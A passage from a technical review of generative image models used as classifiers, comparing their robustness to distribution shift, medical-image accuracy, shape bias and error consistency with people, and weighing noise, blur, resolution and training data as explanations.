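| VAR (autoregressive) | 65.6% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 39.0% | 8.3% |
| A-VARC+ (autoregressive) | 71.7% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 39.1% | 7.2% |
| RandAR, 20 orders (autoregressive) | 78.0% | 46.3% | 58.9% | 68.7% | 14.5% |

The generative classifiers scored between 25.5% and 46.3% on ImageNet-R, and the two discriminative ones scored 40.9% and 47.6%. One can therefore predict very little about a classifier's accuracy on renditions just from knowing that it is generative. The diffusion classifier did worse than ViT on every set in the table.

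These raw figures mix robustness with general quality, since VAR is also weak on ordinary photographs. Sudakov and colleagues include results for five ResNets, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, which make a rough estimate of effective robustness possible. Fitting a straight line to the ResNets' accuracy on ordinary photographs and on each shifted set gives the accuracy to expect from a standard discriminative network. For the extra-large models, the differences from that line are:

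| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R, points above the line | ImageNet-Sketch, points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | +6 | +3 |
| RandAR, 20 orders | 81.3% | +11 | +14 |
| DiT | 77.2% | +2 | +9 |
| A-VARC+ | 71.9% | −9 | −8 |
| SiT (diffusion) | 69.7% | −7 | +2 |
| VAR | 63.0% | −5 | +1 |

The line is fitted to only five ResNets, and one of them lies nearly 3 points below it on ImageNet-R, so only large differences from it are meaningful. RandAR is well above the line on both ImageNet-R and sketches. DiT is above it on sketches but not on ImageNet-R, and the other three generative classifiers are near or below it. Sketches keep an object's outline but not its texture, so a preference for shape may explain the gains on them.

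The large RandAR and ResNet-152 can also be compared without any line, because they were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, at 78.0% and 78.3%. RandAR was ahead by 5 percentage points on renditions, 10 on sketches, 15 under Gaussian noise and 4 under JPEG compression.

Neither study found such an advantage on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and in unusual places. The extra-large models of Sudakov and colleagues scored 45.5% (DINOv2), 39.7% (RandAR) and 32.1% (DiT). On 113 of ObjectNet's classes, Chen and colleagues reported 34.7% for ResNet-50 and 29.4% for DiT. The gains from generative classifiers thus depend on the kind of shift, and these classifiers do not handle changes of viewpoint well.

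### Whether denoising explains the robustness

Chen and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on shifted images of 100 ImageNet classes. Their generative classifier, A-VARC+, matched ResNet-18 in accuracy on ordinary photographs (89.3% against 88.4%) and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs (79.3% against 79.1%). It did worse on renditions (33.1% against 41.2%) and sketches (34.0% against 43.8%), and was clearly ahead only on ImageNet-A (10.0% against 3.6%). The sets had about ten pictures per class, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points.

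The lead on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The dataset's makers chose photographs that were hard for a ResNet, so any classifier that makes different mistakes from a ResNet will look robust on it. ViT-B/16, an ordinary discriminative transformer, got 21.7% in the same test. The same caution applies to the earlier evidence of effective robustness on ImageNet-A that Li and colleagues cite from the 2023 work on diffusion classifiers.

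In Chen and colleagues' test, the diffusion classifier reached 53.7% accuracy on sketches, far above A-VARC+. Because A-VARC+, which is autoregressive, and an older normalizing flow did not share this strength, Chen and colleagues suggest that it comes from training a model to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. If so, the causal and gradient arguments would not be needed to explain the results on these sets.

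Later results for RandAR, an autoregressive model, are evidence against this idea. RandAR was more accurate than DiT on every shifted version of ImageNet that Sudakov and colleagues tested. They added noise to its tokens in training, but this was not the source of the robustness. The large model's accuracy was 46.9% on renditions and 40.9% on sketches without the noise, and 46.3% and 40.6% with it. A generative classifier therefore does not need to remove noise to be robust to these shifts, although removing noise may still be one way to achieve this robustness.

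Averaging over token orders mattered much more. Sudakov and colleagues trained one version of the large model on a fixed row-by-row order and another on random orders:

| Version | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 70.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Random, 1 order | 67.0% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% |
| Random, 20 orders | 76.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 14.6% |

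The second and third rows describe the same trained network and differ only in scoring, yet accuracy rises by 12 points on both renditions and sketches. Sudakov and colleagues attribute the gain to evidence for the right class coming from more of the object. With a single order, the evidence was concentrated on a few parts of the object, while with 20 orders it covered most of the object's shape. A classifier that depends on a few parts is more likely to fail when a cartoon or a sketch leaves them out.

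Even the version with a single fixed order got 30.1% on sketches, compared with 21.2% for ResNet-18, which has nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (70.6%). The failure of A-VARC+ on sketches may therefore be specific to VAR models or their tokenizer.

Part of it came from fine-tuning the model against wrong labels, which makes its training somewhat more like a discriminative classifier's. With likelihoods averaged over ten perturbed versions of each image, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 88.3% to 89.7% and lowered it on sketches from 40.4% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps the model tell the classes apart within the training distribution but somewhat reduces its accuracy under larger shifts.

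### Medical images

Shortcuts could be especially harmful in medical imaging, and the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals shows how easily they arise. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, tested whether diffusion classifiers could detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert and melanoma in photographs of skin lesions from ISIC. After balancing the classes, they had 20,404 X-rays and 10,212 skin photographs, and they kept a random tenth of each for testing.

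| Classifier | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.9% | 95.0% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| Diffusion U-Net, from scratch | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| DiT, from scratch | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

The diffusion classifiers that Favero and colleagues call competitive were about as accurate as the discriminative transformers on chest X-rays but at least 5 points behind ResNet-50, a gap too large to be chance with about 2,000 test images. On skin lesions, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion came within about a point of the best network, while the U-Net and the DiT trained from scratch were 4.1 and 5.5 points behind that network. Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning was no better than guessing on X-rays and worse than guessing on skin lesions, so a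 general image generator needs fine-tuning before it can be used. The diffusion classifiers had little tuning and no data augmentation, which may have lowered their accuracy. With 501 noise draws, classifying one image took 3.72 seconds on a fast graphics card.

The test images were a random sample from the same collections as the training images, so these figures do not measure whether the models rely on shortcuts. Testing robustness would require training on images from some hospitals and evaluating on images from others.

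Favero and colleagues suggest that diffusion classifiers can also help reveal shortcuts. The model adds noise to a patient's medical image and removes it again under the opposite diagnosis, and a map of the differences shows what it changed. In their examples, the fluid around the lungs shrank and a melanoma took on the colour of a harmless lesion. If the model also altered a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a doctor would see that it associates the marker with the disease. These examples illustrate the idea, but testing it would require planting a known marker and checking whether the maps reveal it.

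*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* presents CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier trained on 32,619 images of blood cells. The paper uses the quality of the model's generated images as evidence that it learned the shapes of the cells rather than shortcuts based on image artefacts. Ten expert haematologists tried to tell generated images from real ones, and the paper reports that they could not.

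Realistic samples do not show that a model has avoided learning artefacts. Real images contain artefacts too, so a model that reproduced one laboratory's staining habits along with the cells would produce more convincing fakes. Realistic samples also do not reveal which features decide a classification, since a classifier can generate realistic images while relying on other features to classify them. The paper's separate tests under changed imaging conditions are more relevant evidence.

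Camelyon17 is the only medical dataset here on which two teams have tested generative classifiers with images from a new hospital. One diffusion model reached 90.8% accuracy on those images, while two others reached 58.6% and 52.5%. All three were at least 98% accurate on images from the hospitals seen in training, so accuracy there would not have revealed the difference.

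## Shape bias and human-like errors in image generators used as classifiers

A preference for shape over texture may explain why RandAR and DiT did unexpectedly well on sketches. Vision researchers measure this preference with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. The best-known results for generative classifiers come from Jaini and colleagues, who tested three image generators and compared their mistakes with people's.

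### Shape against texture

The cue-conflict test uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The result might be a dog covered in clock faces. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the standard set combines 160 shape images with 48 texture images from 16 everyday classes, and contains 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs. If a classifier chooses the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, then

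shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The calculation ignores all other answers. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 of these pictures and answers with the shape 450 times, the texture 150 times and something else 400 times. Its shape bias is 450/600, or 75%. Another classifier that answers with the shape 90 times, the texture 10 times and something else 900 times has a shape bias of 90%, although it recognised only a fifth as many shapes.

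### Counting shared errors

A person and a model can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures overlap. For each picture, one records only whether each of them was right, then computes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures that the model and the person both got right or both got wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is right 70% of the time, p_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If p_obs is 0.7, κ is (0.7 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.29 is what would result if the model copied the person's answers on 29% of the pictures and answered independently on the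 rest.

Unequal accuracies limit κ, so a model that is much more accurate than people cannot get a high score. If people are right on 72% of the pictures and a model on 95%, one must be right where the other is wrong on at least 23% of them, and κ cannot exceed 0.24.

### Three image generators from 2022

Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Parti, all from 2022, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They compared these with 52 discriminative networks, with CLIP, and with three versions of ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. The 17 test sets include sketches, silhouettes, the cue-conflict pictures and twelve kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise. Ninety people had previously classified the same pictures in a laboratory, for a total of 85,120 answers. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment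 of Vision Models*, note that people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, so the human errors were made after a very brief look.

The table gives selected results, with the human averages from Wolff and colleagues. Accuracy covers all 17 sets, and error consistency is always measured against people.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
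| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (autoregressive) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Individual people had a shape bias between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range, and no earlier model did. The other two columns don't separate generative from discriminative models. ViT-22B was the most accurate, Parti did little better than ResNet-50, and Stable Diffusion had the same error consistency as ViT-22B. Imagen had the highest error consistency, but it led CLIP by only 0.03. Klein and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the 52 discriminative networks on this benchmark and found that every network's interval overlapped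 with its neighbours' in the ranking. The gap between people and models remained, but differences as small as Imagen's lead may not be reliable.

On the cue-conflict pictures alone, the generators' errors resembled people's, while the discriminative models' errors resembled one another's. This may add little to the shape-bias result, because if the shape's class counts as the right answer, any two observers who classify by shape will tend to be right on the same pictures.

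Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, image resolution, training data and language encoder. The results therefore describe how these three systems behave but don't establish that the generative objective is the cause.

### Rotated, filtered and ambiguous pictures

All three generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also struggled to draw an upside-down dog, which suggests that classification tests can reveal gaps in what a generator can draw.

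Imagen also did much worse than people on high-pass filtered pictures, which keep fine lines and lose smooth areas. Stable Diffusion and Parti did better than Imagen. Jaini and colleagues suspect that Imagen's noise-level weights, which favour low noise, are the cause. This explanation is puzzling, because fine detail survives best at low noise, so such weights ought to help. Imagen also received every picture at 64 × 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture removes fine lines.

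The tests with visual illusions were informal. The pictures included the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, and objects in which people see faces, such as a rock. The team prompted Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse to reconstruct each picture under a description such as "an image of a duck". They counted a reconstruction as showing understanding if the animal or face appeared where people see it and in the same pose. The duck faced left and the rabbit faced right, as they do for people.

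The reconstructions are weak evidence for understanding because there were only four pictures and no score. Each reconstruction also starts from the picture itself, so the original lines already limit where a beak or a pair of ears can go. A stronger test would mix ambiguous pictures with similar drawings in which people see only one animal, and check whether the model's likelihoods for "duck" and "rabbit" are close only for the ambiguous ones.

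### Where the record stands in 2026

The record for error consistency has passed from a generative model to a discriminative one. Wolff and colleagues slightly blurred the test pictures before classifying them with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative CLIP network. Its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and its shape bias from 60% to 96%, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The blurred shape bias and accuracy equal the human averages. Imagen still has the highest shape bias, at 99%. The team tried different amounts of blur on the benchmark itself, which favours their result, but a filter taken from measurements of human eyesight gave an error consistency of 0.365.

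These scores are below the highest possible error consistency, which Wolff and colleagues calculate to be 0.674, for a classifier that is right 67% of the time. Accuracy alone has become less informative. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images, some large vision transformers match or exceed human accuracy, yet error consistency ranges from 0 to 0.4 across models.

The 92% to 99% range comes from models that are now four years old, and these comparisons don't include newer image generators. Chen and colleagues tested DiT, VAR and MeanFlow on drawings and unusual photographs but not on cue conflicts, and Wolff and colleagues still used Imagen as their generative reference in 2026.

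*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tests shape bias in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. It uses both question answering and captioning. The scores of such models probably depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on vision, since even CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one prompt and 57% with 80 prompts.

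Training with language may encourage models to use shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape on a small cue-conflict set. All three 2022 generators learned from captions, so part of their shape bias could also come from language.

The best evidence that the generative objective matters comes from *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), in which Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues trained one architecture on the same data with different mixes of the two objectives. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed models, well above ResNet-50. They left out the purely generative model because it had not learned to classify images. Error consistency also improved with a mixture, but stayed below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.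 The generative objective can raise shape bias by itself, though in this experiment it did not raise it to the level of the 2022 generators.

### What the ratio hides

A model's shape bias can rise because it gets better at shapes or because it gets worse at textures. Kim and colleagues show the second case by storing the weights of ResNets at lower and lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate, and their shape bias on the standard test went up. On a separate measure of how well they recognised each cue, they got worse at both shapes and textures.

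Part of the 96% shape bias measured in humans may reflect unclear textures in the images, since people who can't identify a texture can only answer with the shape. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in the images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a version of kappa for many raters.

Their replacement test has 6,000 images in 20 classes, chosen so that people and networks can recognise ten of the classes by shape and ten by texture. It scores each cue separately by averaging 1/rank, where rank is the correct class's position among all the classes the model knows. A correct class ranked second counts 0.5, and one ranked hundredth counts 0.01. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

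*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by removing one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. It found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of a part, rather than on texture. So the contrast between shape-biased generators and texture-biased networks comes partly from the cue-conflict pictures. However, Imagen's 71% accuracy rules out the possibility that it has a high shape-bias score while recognising almost nothing. Testing the generators on the balanced images would show how much of the contrast remains.

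### Does shape bias predict accuracy after a shift?

The results of Jaini and colleagues give little reason to think that a stronger shape bias makes a classifier more accurate. Parti had a shape bias of 92% and an accuracy of 58%, while ViT-L had a shape bias of 42% and an accuracy of 73%. A ResNet-50 trained and tested with added noise reached a shape bias of 78%, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 43%.

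Other studies find that the relation between shape bias and accuracy depends on the shift. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained with different image alterations. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on changes of style and fell on noise, so there was no overall gain. Shape-biased networks have an almost built-in advantage on changes of style, because such images replace the texture and keep the shape. That advantage can't fully explain why RandAR beat an equally accurate ResNet under noise as well as on sketches.

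*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, the most texture-biased network (13% shape bias) did 10.4% worse than the best network (17% shape bias). Such a small difference in bias is unlikely to explain the gap in performance.

The correlation between shape bias and accuracy can even change sign. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, the more texture-biased ones were more accurate on ordinary photographs, but among models with the same training and different architectures, the more shape-biased ones were more accurate. On the balanced images, accuracy correlated with sensitivity to both cues.

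*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), however, describes a pretraining method that starts with shapes and reports both a higher shape bias and better accuracy under distribution shift. But pretraining also changes much else in a network, so the accuracy gain may not come from the shape bias.

A network's accuracy doesn't show how strong its shape bias is. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared 15 networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. They had almost the same accuracy but differed in how strongly they preferred shape to colour.

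### When shape is the shortcut

The cue-conflict test compares only shape with texture, so a network with a perfect score could still use other shortcuts. The network that told stars from moons by their position used neither shape nor texture. A shape-biased network could also easily learn the shape of the metal token on a hospital's X-rays, and a shape-biased bird classifier could rely on the outlines of trees and waves in the background.

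Shape is the wrong feature to favour when classifying hair colour in CelebA, because it includes hair length but not colour. A classifier that favoured shape would tend to rely on the correlation between long hair and blond hair, which fails for blond men.

The features that models rely on also differ by field. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday photographs rely most on shape, while models for medical images depend more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture. These may or may not be the right features to use. The colour of a tissue slide, for example, depends on both the tissue and how the hospital stained it, so a classifier that relies on colour could be picking up signs of the disease, the hospital or both.

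## How much noise, blur and training data explain

Jaini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models rely more on shape than texture because their training adds noise to every picture, and noise hides texture. If so, a discriminative network trained on noisy pictures should also rely more on shape, and the diffusion models' shape bias would be weak evidence about the effects of modelling p(x|y). This explanation applies to Imagen and Stable Diffusion but not to Parti, which is trained without diffusion noise.

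### Why noise hides texture first

An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency f, measured here in cycles across the picture. An animal's outline consists mostly of waves that repeat a few times, and its fur of waves that repeat dozens of times. Wolff and colleagues use the standard approximation that the power of these waves in natural images falls as 1/f². Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. In the noisy picture of a diffusion model, √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, the ratio of image power to noise power is therefore

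SNR(f) = [ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)] · A / f²

The constant A depends on the picture's contrast and size. About 400 is realistic for a photograph 224 pixels wide with pixel values between −1 and 1. The noise becomes stronger than the image above the frequency where the ratio is 1, which is 20 · √(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)). Suppose the outline has a frequency of 3 cycles and the fur a pattern that repeats every five pixels, or 45 cycles:

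| ᾱ | Noise is stronger above | Ratio for the outline | Ratio for the fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | no frequency in the picture | 4,400 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 60 cycles | 400 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 cycles | 44 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 7 cycles | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2 cycles | 0.4 | 0.002 |

Over a wide range of noise levels, a network can detect an animal's outline but not its fur. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the compressed images that models such as Stable Diffusion work on.

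Diffusion models generate images from coarse to fine. *One Stone with Two Birds* (2025) tracked images as a diffusion model removed the noise. Average brightness hardly changed from the start, while edge sharpness, local contrast and texture complexity rose steadily in the later steps.

The effect depends on the noise having equal power at all frequencies. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control* (2025), high-frequency noise mainly removed sharpness and texture, while low-frequency noise mainly removed general shapes. Diffusion training with different noise could therefore favour texture.

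### A ResNet trained on noisy pictures

Jaini and colleagues tested their idea on a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each training picture they drew a number u between 0 and 1, multiplied the pixels by √u and added noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − u). This is heavy noise. At u = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.71, as large as the whole range of the scaled pixel values. Learning became harder, so they made 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. The accuracy and error consistency below are for the 17 shifted test sets:

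| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and at test time | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Adding noise during training was enough to raise shape bias by 36 points. This is good evidence that a discriminative network can acquire much of the preference for shape without modelling its inputs. The noise did almost nothing for accuracy on distorted pictures, which stayed far below the 69% to 71% of Stable Diffusion and Imagen. So noise may explain why diffusion models favour shape, but not why they recognise distorted pictures so well.

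The 78% is harder to interpret because noise at test time also hides the texture in the pictures. Testing an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy pictures would show how much of the last 21 points comes from this effect alone, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

Jaini and colleagues compared their 78% with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached in 2020 by combining six techniques and augmentations. Augmentations normally apply only during training, so the 57% is probably the better figure to compare with the 62%. Although lower, it is still a striking result for a single change to the training pictures.

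They also found a correlation of 0.59 between shape bias and accuracy on blurred pictures across about 60 models, so one score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. They cite Subramanian and colleagues (2023), who found that shape bias correlates with the width of the band of frequencies a network uses to recognise objects. That band is much wider in networks than in people.

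Such correlations do not always hold when training changes. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports both shape bias and a score for robustness to blur. In nine of its ordinary convolutional networks, the two correlate at about 0.88. A ResNet-101 trained on restyled pictures has a shape bias of 0.825, against 0.181 for the standard version, but its blur score is only 0.372, against 0.616. Adding this network to the nine makes the correlation negative. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape without relying on low frequencies.

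### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues removed fine detail from the test pictures without changing the training. Their best blur, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, keeps about 98% of the contrast of a 3-cycle outline and less than 1% of the contrast of a 45-cycle fur pattern. It raised the shape bias of an OpenCLIP network to the human average. A standard ResNet-101, not trained on noise, reached a shape bias of 80% with a slightly stronger blur, about the same as the ResNet-50 with noise in both training and testing.

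Blurring the test pictures raised error consistency, up to a point, for most of the networks Wolff and colleagues tested, while adding noise lowered it for the ResNet-50. They attribute the benefit of blur to the fact that people also lose fine detail when they see a picture briefly. Training on blurred pictures had worked less well in earlier studies, and they suggest this is because a network used to blur may no longer make the mistakes that blur causes in people.

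Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes all frequencies above 32 cycles per image, including the fur pattern, before the model adds any noise. The noise also hides more in a small picture, because there are fewer pixels to average over. With equal parts of image and noise, the noise is stronger than the image above about 6 cycles, compared with 20 at full size. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP to 64 × 64 and enlarged them again, shape bias rose from 60% to 91% and error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35, while accuracy fell from 78% to 75%.

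They conclude that the resizing, not the generative objective, explains Imagen's human-like behaviour. The experiment shows that resizing is enough to produce such scores in another network, but not that it produced them in Imagen, whose input size they did not change. It also leaves a gap between 91% and Imagen's 99%. The claim about error consistency is better supported, because the resized OpenCLIP network exceeds Imagen's 0.31.

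Resolution can't explain the shape bias of the other two generators. The test pictures are 224 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion enlarges them to 512 pixels and Parti to 256, so neither loses detail at this step. Noise could still explain Stable Diffusion's bias, but not Parti's.

### Shape bias without diffusion noise

Parti has a shape bias of 92%, so a generative classifier can prefer shape without learning to remove noise. The generative objective may not be the reason, because Parti was also trained on captioned images and uses a language encoder.

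The energy-based models of Chang Ortega and colleagues are a cleaner case because they learned from ImageNet alone, without captions or a denoising loss. The mixed versions reached a shape bias of nearly 70%. The models work on images compressed by a pretrained autoencoder, which could itself have removed texture, so the researchers also tested the autoencoder's output without their own training. It matched people less well than the mixed models did.

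They also changed the test pictures in small, noisy steps to make them more likely under each model. This raised shape bias further in models with a generative share of at least 0.3 and had almost no effect on the purely discriminative one. The steps weakened fine texture and preserved overall shape, much as a blur would. The frequency and generative accounts may therefore overlap, and generative training may be one way a network learns to discount fine texture.

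Generating images from coarse to fine does not by itself make a model good at classifying sketches. Sudakov and colleagues point out that one can view diffusion as autoregression over frequencies, starting with the lowest. VAR models also start with the coarsest grid, but the large VAR classifier reached only 17.7% accuracy on sketches, against 30.1% for a RandAR model that reads tokens row by row. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs differed by less than 5 points. One possible reason is that VAR's score adds up the contributions of all tokens, and most tokens belong to the fine grids, which therefore dominate the likelihood even though the model predicts them last.

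Chen and colleagues based their case for denoising on sketch accuracy, which is only an indirect measure of shape bias. A cue-conflict test of DiT and RandAR, both trained on ImageNet alone, would measure shape bias directly.

### What the noise-level weights do

A diffusion classifier's score combines many noise levels, so its preference for shape also depends on how much weight each level gets. For Imagen, Jaini and colleagues weighted the picture error by exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). This weight seems to favour low noise, so it was unclear how it could cause Imagen's poor results on high-pass filtered pictures.

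The conversion from noise error to picture error may resolve it, because the conversion factor, (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, is tiny when there is little noise. With the cosine schedule, a common choice in which ᾱ = cos²(πt/2), this factor is tan²(πt/2), and the weights become:

| t | Weight on the picture error | Equivalent weight on the noise error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.0009 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
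| 0.35 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 0.65 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

If Imagen uses this schedule, its score gives nearly clean pictures about a fortieth of the weight it gives pictures at t = 0.35, whereas a classifier that weights all noise errors equally would count them the same. The score then depends little on the noise levels at which fine lines could decide the answer. This would help explain the failure on high-pass pictures and part of the shape bias.

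*Noise Matters* (2025) adjusts the noise used for scoring to make a diffusion classifier more accurate. The adjusted noise moved towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10, whose classes differ mainly in shape and structure, and towards high frequencies on a collection of textures. The best noise thus seems to depend on whether shape or texture separates the classes.

The obvious test is to classify cue-conflict pictures using one noise level at a time. If the classification follows texture at low noise and shape at high noise, Stable Diffusion's 93% shape bias would depend largely on which levels go into the average. The closest work concerns other tasks. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) examines how the choice of noise levels affects three versions of Stable Diffusion on tasks about combinations of objects and attributes. Neither that paper nor *Noise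 Matters* measures shape against texture in the same picture.

### Web-scale training data

The 2022 generators were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, 860 million in Imagen's case. Large discriminative models also tend to have a stronger shape bias than small ones. ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images, has a shape bias of 87%, compared with 42% for a ViT-L trained on 14 million. These two models differ in size as well as training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

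Data alone does not close the gap, because ViT-22B had more than Imagen and still scored lower. Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, a pair of models trained to write image captions using 9 billion image-text pairs. Both had a stronger shape bias than most discriminative networks but a weaker one than the text-to-image generators. CapPa is generative, but it models the text and not the image. Its result suggests that captions and a large amount of data can produce part of the generators' shape bias, and that modelling the image itself may also contribute.

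Generative training can raise shape bias without web data, as it did in energy-based models trained only on ImageNet. But the increase from 70% to more than 90% could come from data, captions, noise, resolution or scale, and no experiment has varied these separately.

### The text encoder

The text encoder alone is unlikely to explain why text-to-image models prefer shape. These models represent each class by a prompt, so a good text encoder might produce results that look like an effect of the generative objective. However, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder from CLIP and has a higher shape bias than CLIP.

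Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, set up a better comparison. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with the OpenCLIP network that has the same text encoder, so any difference must come from the rest of the two systems or from the way they score pictures. They did not measure shape bias, but they tested whether each system could recognise attributes. Some pictures showed a single object and others a pair, where a careless classifier might assign the banana's yellow to the strawberry:

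| Attribute | OpenCLIP, one object | Diffusion, one object | OpenCLIP, two objects | Diffusion, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 95.8% | 77.6% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| Shape | 98.0% | 81.2% | 38.2% | 55.4% |
| Material or texture | 64.4% | 36.6% | 25.9% | 7.9% |

The diffusion classifier was worse at recognising a colour or shape by itself but better at assigning it to the right object. Fathi and colleagues state that its accuracy on pairs was higher in all their additional categories, but their figures for material contradict this.

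In the single-object tests, the diffusion classifier also fell furthest behind on material. This fits the frequency calculation, because these tests used only noise levels 800 to 999 of 1,000, where little texture should survive. The tests can't show whether the noise caused the gap or Stable Diffusion is generally weak at recognising materials.

In the same study, Fathi and colleagues report evidence against the idea that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. On photographs from 20 classes with altered backgrounds, the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP. A likely reason is that the squared error covers the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. A diffusion classifier can thus prefer shape to texture and still rely heavily on the background.

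### One prompt or eighty

Jaini and colleagues gave each generator a single prompt per class. For CLIP they report two settings, because CLIP users often average over 80 prompts:

| CLIP | Shape bias | Accuracy on shifted sets | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |

The same CLIP network has a shape bias 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80. The generators' shape bias is 12 to 19 points higher than CLIP's when CLIP uses one prompt, and 35 to 42 points higher when it uses 80. Using one prompt matches the generators' setting better, but CLIP is most accurate with 80.

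No single number of prompts suits every model. The CapPa models did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs with 80 prompts than with one, so Jaini and colleagues tested them with one. Running the generators with 80 prompts would show whether their shape bias is as sensitive to the number of prompts as CLIP's. For Parti this would take 80 passes per class, which is feasible with 16 classes. So far, the generators rank above CLIP whether CLIP uses one prompt or 80, but the size of their lead changes.

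### Noise and the shortcut benchmarks

Fewer of these problems affect the results on shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained their image models from random weights and used class labels instead of prompts, so web data, captions and text encoders can't explain the high worst-group accuracy. They also trained the diffusion model without weight decay or dropout. Noise remains a possible explanation, because the diffusion model saw noisy images throughout training and none of the discriminative methods in the main comparison adds noise.

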